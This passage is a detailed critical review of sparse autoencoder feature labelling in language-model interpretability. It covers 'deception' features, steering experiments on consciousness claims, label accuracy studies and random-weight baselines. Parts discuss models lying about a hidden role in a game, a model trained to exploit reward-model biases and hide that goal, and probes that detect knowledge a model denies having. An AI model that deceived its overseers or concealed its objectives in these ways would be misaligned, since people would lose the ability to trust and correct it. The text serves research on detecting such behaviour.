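A likely explanation is that these features respond to deception as a topic. If the texts that activate a feature describe swindlers, spies and unfaithful husbands, "deception and betrayal" is a sensible label. But a model that lies about its role may use exactly the words an honest player would use. Those words aren't about deception, and they are false only because of the model's hidden role. A feature could therefore reliably detect stories of betrayal without responding to the model's own state when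 the model deceives someone.

The experiment shows only that features with these labels were mostly inactive on a set of lies from one model, and that steering similar features in another model seldom stopped it from lying. This does not establish the explanation. The game's description even poses a difficulty for it, because the description contains the word "deception", so features for talk of deception should have fired when the model read it. The paper does not report activations on the description and on the false answers separately. If the features fired on the description but not on the answers, that would support the explanation. If they fired on neither, the labels may be wrong even about ordinary text.

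Several other explanations would fit the same results:

- **The wrong layer.** An SAE reads the model's activity at one place, which for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 SAE is layer 50. The model might represent the falsity of its answer somewhere else.
- **A weak SAE.** *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did about as well as trained SAEs on several standard tests. If an SAE's features are that uninformative, their silence reveals little about the model.
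- **Too few features.** The keyword search would have missed any feature that fires on lies but has a label about something else, such as "board games".
- **Lying spread over many features.** *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes the signal of deception in Gemma 3 as distributed and suggests combining many weak classifiers. That work studied lies that the models had been instructed to tell.

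There is some evidence that steering can reduce lying. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), suppression steering turned some of Llama 3.1 70B's fabricated answers into honest ones, far more often than steering in a random direction did. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on few scenarios, and the lies were of a different kind from those DeLeeuw and colleagues studied. Still, the result makes it more plausible that DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the wrong features than that no steering could have worked.

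DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried ignoring the labels. For 149 prompts about insider trading, they ranked an SAE's roughly 65,000 features by how much their average activation differed between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The two groups of cases separated visibly on plots. The researchers take this as a sign that the combined activity of many features is more informative than a few labelled ones.

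But two of the most discriminating features in the SAE for the smaller Llama model were labeled "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The method may simply have separated texts with details of a trade from texts without them. With so many features and so few prompts, some features would also separate the groups by chance.

A better test for a deception feature would keep the words of the answer the same and change only whether they are true. Researchers could assign the model to a red or a blue side and have it process the answer "I'm on the red side" or "I'm on the blue side". The answer is true in two of the four combinations and false in the other two. A feature that responds only to the assigned side, or only to the side named in the answer, would be equally active on truths and lies. A feature for the model's own lying should be active only when the answer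 is false.

### Claims of experience and the "deception" features

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) draws a much larger conclusion from features with such labels. When prompted to keep their attention on their own act of focusing, models from several companies usually described some kind of experience. Berg and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were role-playing.

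The researchers used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the prompt about focusing, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed two to four of the features together, and in 16% when they amplified them.

Berg and colleagues had expected the opposite if the claims of experience were role-play, since amplifying role-play should then produce more of them. They do not claim that current models are conscious, but they argue that the result, taken at face value, implies that the models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences. Even this narrower argument works only if the features represent the model's own deception or role-play, rather than text about these subjects.

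Berg and colleagues mainly checked the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw answers based on common misconceptions. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and it was more truthful with them suppressed in 28 of 29 categories. They therefore suggest that the features may belong to a general "honesty axis".

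However, a model can give a false answer without lying, either because it has learned a misconception or because steering has disrupted it. The language model that judged the answers could choose only "truthful" or "deceptive", so mistakes counted as deception. The reported results also compare suppression only with amplification, not with the unsteered model, so the entire difference could come from amplification making the answers worse.

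In other controls, the model made no claims of experience in response to three different prompts, including one about the history of Rome, whether the researchers suppressed or amplified the features. Steering also had little effect on most kinds of content that models learn to avoid, although the average toxicity rating was 1.00 with suppression and 2.05 with amplification, on a scale from 1 to 5. These controls are evidence against the idea that steering loosens the model's restrictions in general. They don't test whether the labels are correct, because the researchers steered the same features each time.

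Steering random features with equal strength would show whether the effect depends on these particular features, but it would not confirm their labels. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, switching off 200 selected features had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones. A check of the answers showed that the intervention mainly made the model invent things, although the features had seemed to control whether it answered or declined according to what it knew. For people and things it should have known, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

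The meaning of "suppression" is also uncertain. Berg and colleagues suppressed a feature by adding a negative multiple of its direction. This removes some of the feature's contribution if it is active, but if it is already at zero, the change pushes the model in the opposite direction, which the label doesn't describe. They report the effects of steering, but not whether the features were active when the unsteered model denied being conscious, as they should have been if the denials were deceptive and the labels were right.

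The replies published in the paper suggest that the features may instead make the model more likely to talk about pretence. With the features amplified, it described itself as "simply simulating responses" and as a machine that maintains "the illusion of awareness", and called its words "a fabrication of awareness". A model that describes itself as a simulation will naturally deny being conscious. Suppressing the features would reduce such talk and leave the claims of consciousness that the prompt encourages. Several of the other denials don't mention pretence, so this is only a possibility, but it would explain the direction of the effect without assuming that any answer was a lie.

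*The Secret Agenda* gives a further reason for doubt. Both studies steered "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" in Llama 3.3 70B. If suppressing this feature made the model more honest in general, the model should have lied less often in the game, yet it lied even at −1. Berg and colleagues could reply that they stayed between −0.6 and +0.6, where Goodfire's features are most stable, and that a lie told as a move in a game may work differently. Running both tasks at the same settings could settle this.

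### What critics answered

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that this is what happens. On this view, the model is continuing a familiar kind of text rather than role-playing, so the deception features have nothing to detect. That explains how a claim of experience could be false while the features are suppressed, but not why amplifying them produces denials. The talk of pretence might explain the denials.

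In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested the denials without using labelled features. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of models from three families to predict the true answer to a question even when the model gave a false one. The training questions had known answers, and in some runs they told the model to always say yes or always say no. They also included questions about knowledge that a model probably has but may have learned to deny having, such as how to make weapons.

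The most reliable classifier passed a test on new subjects. When models denied knowing about fraud or cybersecurity, the classifier usually indicated that the true answer was yes. This is a more direct check than TruthfulQA because the models' answers here probably differ from what they represent as true. When models denied being sentient, the classifier gave no clear sign that they were untruthful.

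Kaiser and Enderby also tried a prompt similar to Berg and colleagues'. For Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the average probability of answering yes to questions about the model's own sentience from 0.22 to 0.45. The classifier's estimate rose only from 0.20 to 0.22, which doesn't support the idea that the prompt had uncovered a hidden belief. But with this prompt the classifier's estimate for the same questions about *humans* fell from 0.98 to 0.54, so the classifier may not work well in this setting.

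The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since Kaiser and Enderby did not steer their models. They suggest that steering could change what a model represents as true instead of stopping it from lying. Applying the classifier before and during steering would help test this. If suppressing the features stops a lie, the classifier should already indicate "yes" before steering, while the model still says no. If it changes the model's belief, the classifier's output should change along with the answer.

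### Features as leads and as alarms

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit exercise with a model trained to exploit biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Searching labelled SAE features helped teams find the objective. *43 sae features differentiate concealment from confession* describes a later replication with Llama 3.3 70B. The replication's weights, training data and interpretability tools are public, so other researchers can check whether features with promising labels fire when this model conceals something.

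The search's success is compatible with the failures in *The Secret Agenda* because a label used in a search only has to suggest where to look. An auditor can then read the activating texts, question the model or examine its training data, so a wrong label mostly wastes time. A search can also succeed when many of the relevant features have useless labels, as long as a few have good ones.

Suppose that ten features are related to a model's lies and each fires on a different tenth of them. Each has a 30% chance of a label good enough to turn up in a search. If these chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one of the ten is

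$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$$

The search would find three of these features on average. That would be plenty for an auditor looking for a lead, but an alarm built from them would miss 70% of the lies. These numbers are invented, and real labelling errors are unlikely to be independent when one labeller wrote all the labels.

An auditor can read the transcript to check whether the model lied when a "deception" feature fires, but nothing prompts a check when the feature stays inactive. Four of the features in the Gemma experiment would each have failed to flag most of the known lies.

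## Fifty labels checked by hand, and features that predict the next word

When DeLeeuw and colleagues amplified a feature labelled as being about articles and linking words, their model produced confessions, an effect missing from the label. In a small check of automatic labels posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne found the same kind of omission among ordinary features.

### Nineteen faulty labels

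They took the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled them using Delphi. The researchers also obtained a human label for each feature as a comparison. They wanted a label to meet five conditions:

- It accounts for most of the feature's activations.
- It takes one or two short sentences.
- It allows for edge cases and weaker activations.
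- It makes clear where the pattern ends.
- It states the feature's effect on the output, if there is a clear one.

A label that missed any of these counted as a failure, and 19 of the 50 did.

| Main fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes inputs when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| False | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Total | 19 of 50 (38%) |

One of the false labels was "short substrings", given to feature 36, which fires on tokens that end in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that language models have trouble spotting a pattern of letters in a handful of examples. The label for feature 44 was accurate but ran to 89 words, because it listed individual markers for days and times. The researchers describe the pattern as "temporal information in formal event announcements".

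With only 50 features, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 26% to 52%. The 38% also combines faults that matter to different people. Only nine labels (18%, with an interval of about 10% to 31%) were false, too broad or too narrow, which would mislead someone who uses a feature to detect a topic. The seven that missed an effect on the output would mainly mislead someone who wants to steer the model.

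Parkhamchuk and Payne both set and applied the criteria, so another team might get different counts. They studied only one SAE and reported their results in an informal post, which contains at least one mistake. They cite *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but most features in that study had high sensitivity.

### Reading a feature through the model's vocabulary

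The seven features in the second row of the table are output-centric, meaning that the words they make more likely describe them better than the words that activate them. Researchers find the words a feature makes more likely by using the same step that the model uses to choose its next token. After the last layer, the model multiplies its list of numbers by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely.

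A feature's direction $w_i$, its column in the SAE's decoder, is a list of the same length, so researchers can multiply it by the same matrix:

$$\ell_i = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(w_i)$$

Here LN is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The feature would promote the tokens with the highest values in $\ell_i$ if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged. Researchers call this method the logit lens. Later layers can alter the direction, so the list of tokens is only a prediction of the feature's effect, and confirming that prediction requires an intervention.

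A labeller given only input text can easily miss a feature's effect on the next word. Suppose a feature makes "York" more likely. It might fire on "New" in "she moved to New York", on "of" in "the Duke of York", and on "New" in "a flight to New Orleans", where the model wrongly predicted "York". In these snippets only "New" and "of" are marked, so the labeller might produce the label "words in place names and titles". "York" is unmarked in the first two snippets and absent from the third.

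In the fifty-label check, the human label for feature 11 was "this feature anticipates the next token being related to applications". It scored 55% on detection, hardly better than guessing, while Delphi's label, which described patterns in the input, scored 85.5%. To use the human label, the scorer has to work out whether the model would at some point expect a word about applications, even if no such word follows, whereas it can apply Delphi's label just by looking for the inputs named.

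Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are output-centric, and they consider the automatic labels for all of these wrong. For feature 11, "incomplete" seems fairer than "wrong", because the label scores 85.5% and so predicts fairly well when the feature fires. But someone who amplified the feature would probably get more words about applications, which they would not have expected from Delphi's label.

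### Labels written from the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of evidence for labelling a feature. The usual kind is a set of texts that activate the feature most strongly. The second is the logit lens, which gives the labeller the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. For the third, the researchers held the feature at a high value while the model read 32 short random texts, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels based on the second and third kinds of evidence, and most of the labels based on activating texts came from public directories.

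The researchers then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and had the model continue three neutral openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

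The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test and then the percentage that passed the output test. Some of the SAEs read the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer, while others read what a block of neurons adds to it.

| Units | Activating texts | Logit lens | Amplification | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B features, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
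| Gemma 2 2B features, neuron blocks | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B features, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Labels written from activating texts did better on the input test in every row, but in two rows they did barely better than guessing on the output test. Labels written from outputs usually predicted the effect better, though not for the Llama features, where the logit lens did worse than activating texts and amplification did about the same. The paper's statement that the pattern holds across all models is therefore too strong. Combining all three kinds of evidence helped most for the Gemma features. Part of that gain may come simply from giving the labeller more evidence, since the activating texts were only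 five sentences.

The earlier intervention test on GPT-2 neurons had already cast doubt on whether input-based labels identify what the model uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and colleagues, who found that labels with better input-based scores did slightly worse on an intervention test. Choosing labels by detection or fuzzing score may therefore favour those that are less informative about a feature's effect.

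Labels based on a feature's inputs are often similar to labels based on its outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different parts of what the feature does, and for another 23, the output label named a broader concept. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation.

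A feature in layer 19 shows how the two kinds of label can complement each other. Its input-based label was "References to political events and milestones", and its output-based label was about days, weeks and months. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, the team's blog post about the work, the feature fires on words such as "Election" and "Inauguration" and promotes words such as "year" and "day". It seems to help the model write "election year" or "inauguration day", which neither label would suggest alone.

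Researchers can also use output evidence to label features that have no activating texts. They took 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and tried 1,600 prompts on each. They built the prompts from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, or from labels based on those tokens. Of the residual-stream features, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of the neuron-block features. In nearly three quarters of the successes, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token, so some of these features may still never fire on ordinary text.

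A label based on vocabulary can't describe a feature that tracks something without a word for it, such as a token's position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the output test was noisy and that the labels depended on the prompt's wording. A single list of promoted words may also be too simple, since few of the features Hoang tested had one consistent effect.

### Choosing features to steer by their effect

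Anyone who picks a steering feature by its label relies on the label to predict the feature's effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested a way to choose features without labels. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and computed two scores.

The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are also among these 20. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then took whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranked highest and computed

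$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without. It is close to 1 if the intervention makes one of the 20 tokens almost certain to come next.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is nearly zero. When the researchers amplified it moderately, the model did not write about anything primary. With strong amplification, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and "hair" is the word that the logit lens ranks highest for this feature.

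Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. Parkhamchuk and Payne did their check at layer 20 of the 2B model, which is in the last third of its 26 layers, so their estimate of 15% output-centric features may be too high for earlier layers.

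The output score helped to choose features for steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's set of 20. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, though, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

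AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is more independent. Its concepts come with matching SAE features, and a language model rates whether the steered text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The highest possible combined rating is 2.

| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
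| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement the paper reports comes from comparing its filtered results (third row) with AxBench's (first row). Arad and colleagues' unfiltered results were also better than AxBench's, possibly because they sampled different instructions. Compared with their unfiltered results, selection raised the rating by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. Selection also removes the concepts whose features score badly, so the higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts.

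Two later papers also look for better ways to choose features for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses how close a feature's direction is to those of other features to predict how strongly researchers will have to amplify it, without running the model. The rank correlation reached about 0.55 in absolute value for Gemma 2 and 0.27 for a Llama model, so the method can only narrow the choice.

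### Experts who scored below the programs

Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to fix the faults they had found by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to investigate each feature. This agent could view weak as well as strong examples, see which words the feature promoted, steer the model and test its guesses on new sentences. When it tested a feature that seemed to be about video, its sentences about music videos did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to recorded evidence. The agent also corrected a label that attributed feature 6 to the word "on", when the feature responds to nouns related to television.

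The investigation cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for the whole SAE. It brought no improvement on the usual scores. The researchers compared its labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability experts, who could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. Haiku scored all the labels.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which they scored best |
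|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The post's summary exaggerates the gap when it compares the experts' 58% with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, because the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer penalises careful labels. The experts wrote their labels to meet the five conditions, so the labels include exceptions, boundaries and effects on the output, details that the scorer may fail to apply. Feature 1 supports this explanation. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

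A wrong label can hardly explain that result. To score 97.5%, the scorer must have accepted at least 95% of the activating texts as containing "so far". Anyone applying the expert's label correctly to the same texts would accept those as well. If $n$ is the share of non-activating texts rejected, a score of 59% would then require

$$\tfrac12(0.95+n)=0.59 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 0.23$$

or less, so at least 77% of the non-activating texts would have to contain one of the three phrases. That is very unlikely, so the scorer probably misapplied the label.

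The embedding scores, which don't involve a scorer, suggest the same conclusion. They put the experts less than two percentage points behind, but the encoder is coarse and may miss real differences. As further evidence, an agent's revisions helped a good deal when Han and colleagues tested labels on new sentences, though their agent used a stronger model.

But some of the human labels may really have been worse. The expert's label for feature 7, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. A scorer that was only guessing should score near 50%, so these scores suggest that the label led it to the wrong texts, although Parkhamchuk and Payne say that their manual tests supported the label. Their view that the human labels are better rests on their own criteria. EleutherAI had also found earlier that language models and people write similar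 labels, which gives little reason to assume that human labels are more accurate.

Testing features on new sentences could show which label is better in individual cases. If feature 1 fires on "thus far" and "to date" in a range of sentences, the expert's label is more complete, regardless of its score. Independent judges could run the same test on all 27 features without knowing who wrote each label.

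Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that all three methods may be close to the best possible score, because many SAE features have no clean description. But in their own results, a simple script that tried several ways of writing a label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent, so the scores still had room to rise. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that features may seem impossible to explain because labellers usually get only one attempt. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had many attempts but often used them to reword a label. For feature 7, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. It rarely used steering, because finding a feature's effect on the output didn't raise its score.

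### What the weaker activations look like

The experts' labels were longer partly because the experts looked beyond the top examples. The top examples often had a clear pattern, but the weaker activations looked different and much noisier. Parkhamchuk and Payne put these weaker activations at more than 98% of the total, so a label written from the top examples alone may describe less than 2% of a feature's activations.

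Whether this matters depends partly on how weak the other activations are. Suppose that 2% of a feature's activations have a strength of 10 and the remaining 98% have a strength of 1. The strong ones then supply

$$\frac{2\times10}{2\times10+98\times1}\approx 17\%$$

of the total activation. If strength is squared, as it is in the SAE's reconstruction error, their share is 67%. By the second measure, a label for the strong activations covers most of what the feature contributes, even though it describes few of the occasions.

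If an auditor ignores activations below some threshold, the label has to be right only about the stronger ones, but the auditor may miss cases of partial absorption. Counting every activation above zero avoids this problem but includes many texts that the label doesn't describe.

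## Why a high score does not show that a label is right

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected that the scoring was at fault when the experts' labels scored below the automatic ones. Other researchers have tested the scores directly, mostly on cases that should score low, and often found high scores anyway. These cases were models with random weights, random directions, and labels with errors added on purpose.

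### Models with random weights

A model that has learned nothing has no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether labels for such a model's features would score badly. They took several open models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

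- the ordinary trained model;
- the copy its developers saved before training began;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals, matrix by matrix;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the original output matrix;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that "cat" never looks the same twice.

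For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the labels. They measured fuzzing by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. In the largest of these models, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The paper plots the scores but doesn't list them. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained one, and an earlier experiment on a one-layer model had found a clear difference. So the scores can sometimes be used to distinguish a trained model from a random one, but not reliably.

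The likely reason is that text has a structure of its own, which a random network doesn't destroy. Suppose that a token's vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a matrix $D$, with the mostly-zero list $z$ recording which ones are present, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz+\varepsilon) = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same. If one entry of $z$ stands for the word "trainers", an SAE trained on $Wx$ can still find a feature for "trainers". Real networks do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks. The outputs looked sparse even when the inputs had no structure, which suggests that a random network may also add apparent structure. They leave open whether the preserved or the added structure matters more. In the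 control, scores fell to near chance when tokens lost their consistent vectors, which suggests that the labels depend mainly on structure in the input.

To see what kind of features the random models had, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has $H=0$, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has $H=3$. $H$ tended to be low at every layer of the random models, but it rose from layer to layer in the trained models. Some features of the trained models were both spread over many tokens and well described by their labels. The random models had few if any such features, and their widely spread features generally got poor scores, but the average score does not show this difference.

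One feature from the untrained copy of the largest model shows how a label can make a word detector sound like a concept. Its three published top examples all contain "trainers", which refers to tennis club staff in one, medical training equipment in another and running shoes in the third. The label, however, begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". An untrained network has learned nothing that would distinguish trainers who are people from the other kinds. A plain label, "the word 'trainers'", would be correct and would rightly get a high score, but that score would not show that the model had learned anything.

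Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They mention an earlier study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained models. This result fits their explanation, because a concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to any one token in the record of a game.

### Random parts in an SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one of three restrictions: a decoder fixed at random directions, a decoder whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, or an encoder with fixed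 random weights.

To score the labels, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features of each SAE from up to 15 top examples, then tried to tell 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. With one SAE design, features with the loosely restricted decoder scored 0.88 on average, and those of an ordinary SAE scored 0.90. The features with the loosely restricted decoder also worked about as well as the ordinary ones when the researchers used them to edit facts in the model's output.

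I don't think the 0.88 is as damaging as it looks, because a decoder restricted in this way isn't very random. A direction that has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where training is free to choose $u$, as long as it is at right angles to $r$. The SAE can therefore give a feature a similarity of 0.6 with nearly any direction it needs. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.02$. More importantly, the encoder learns without restriction, and labels of this kind describe when a feature fires.

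The random encoder is the more relevant test because it fixes in advance the direction each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the threshold and the decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That share is far lower than for an ordinary SAE, but still large for features whose directions are arbitrary. This result is consistent with the BERT experiment, in which people found a pattern in the top sentences of random directions as often as in those of real neurons.

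Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction is a more reliable sign that an SAE has found the true features. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features that occurred with very different frequencies. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

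### A test that random directions mostly fail

A later result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) used SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether clinical trials would finish. To test whether the SAE was necessary, Shen repeated the procedure with the 4,096 built-in units of the same layer and with 65,536 untrained random directions. A simple predictor picked the useful units from each set, and a language model labelled them.

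A second model tested each label by using it alone to sort twenty passages, ten that activate the unit and ten that don't. A label passed if the Matthews correlation, a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers, was at least 0.7, which allows at most three mistakes in the twenty passages. The standard test used the most strongly activating passages, and the harder test used passages from the whole range of activation.

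| Labels that passed | Trial completion, standard | Trial completion, harder | Trial size, standard | Trial size, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% | 38% | 16% |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Several differences in design could explain why the gap is so much larger here. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on each random model, and the random encoder in the other study had trained thresholds, but Shen's random directions had neither. All of Shen's passages also came from clinical trial documents, so a broad label such as "medical terms" would fit the wrong passages too, whereas it would score well if the wrong passages were random web text.

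The pass mark also enlarges the gap. In the standard test for trial completion, the median correlation was 0.65 for SAE features and 0.47 for random directions. Those correlations correspond to sorting roughly 82% and 74% of passages correctly, which is a real difference but a smaller one than that between 46% and 20%.

The comparison also has a flaw that favours the SAE. According to the paper's appendices, the predictor selected its SAE features from a list of features that had passed an earlier labelling test, which only 1,772 of 11,082 labelled features (16%) did. The neurons and random directions went through no such filter. The table doesn't show how SAE features would have done without it.

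It is also striking that fewer than half of these features passed again when they got new labels and new passages. The earlier test used only 12 passages, and a label could pass with one mistake, or with two if both were of the same kind. If a label led to the right answer on each passage with a probability of 75%, it would pass about 26% of the time:

$$0.75^{12} + 12(0.25)(0.75^{11}) + 30(0.25^2)(0.75^{10}) \approx 0.26$$

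The last term counts only the 30 ways of making two mistakes of the same kind. Shen also used those same 12 passages to choose the better of two labels for each feature, which makes a label more likely to pass by chance.

A test without automatic labels gives better evidence that the SAE adds something. Experts had annotated the entry criteria of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen found the best single unit on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. SAE features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, random directions detected 19, and neurons detected 5, though there were far fewer neurons to choose from. The filter did not apply to this test. So at least in this SAE, trained features match human concepts better than random directions, even though label scores in other studies have barely differed between the two.

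### Many features with the same label

A label may be accurate for a feature and still not say which feature it is. In McCann's collection, where four in five features share a label, the 722 features have only 235 different labels between them. To express how much is missing, McCann uses bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.50$ bits. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, someone who knows the label still has to choose among $n_a$ of them, which takes $\log_2 n_a$ bits. On average, the labels therefore supply

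$$\log_2 722-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722}\log_2 n_a = 9.50-2.85 = 6.65 \text{ bits}$$

The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" contribute $\tfrac{101}{722}\log_2 101\approx 0.93$ bits, about a third of the shortfall. By contrast, 129 of the labels are each used for only one feature.

The counts have a small error somewhere. McCann lists 470 features from Gemma 2 2B and 277 from Pythia 70M and mentions one duplicate, which should leave 746, not 722. With 746 features, the total needed would be 9.54 bits, so the 24 missing features probably don't matter much.

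A more serious question is whether labels should have to supply all 9.50 bits. Anyone who looks up a feature already knows its model and layer, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in more than one layer. The "plural nouns" features are also spread over 18 combinations of a layer and a component, such as a block of neurons. The paper's text calls these combinations layers, but its table counts them by both layer and component. Knowing the combination would still not be enough to identify a feature, since each has an average of between five and six "plural nouns" features, and ten features labelled "she" all come from a single combination.

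People wrote all of these labels, usually in about three words, and McCann didn't measure automatic ones. Experts sorting features by grammatical role might repeat a category name on purpose. Automatic labels are often longer and more varied, which would reduce exact repeats but not necessarily make the features easier to tell apart. Shen found that about 15% of the 1,772 automatic labels that passed the first test were near-duplicates. That is much lower than McCann's 82.1%, although the two studies counted repeats differently.

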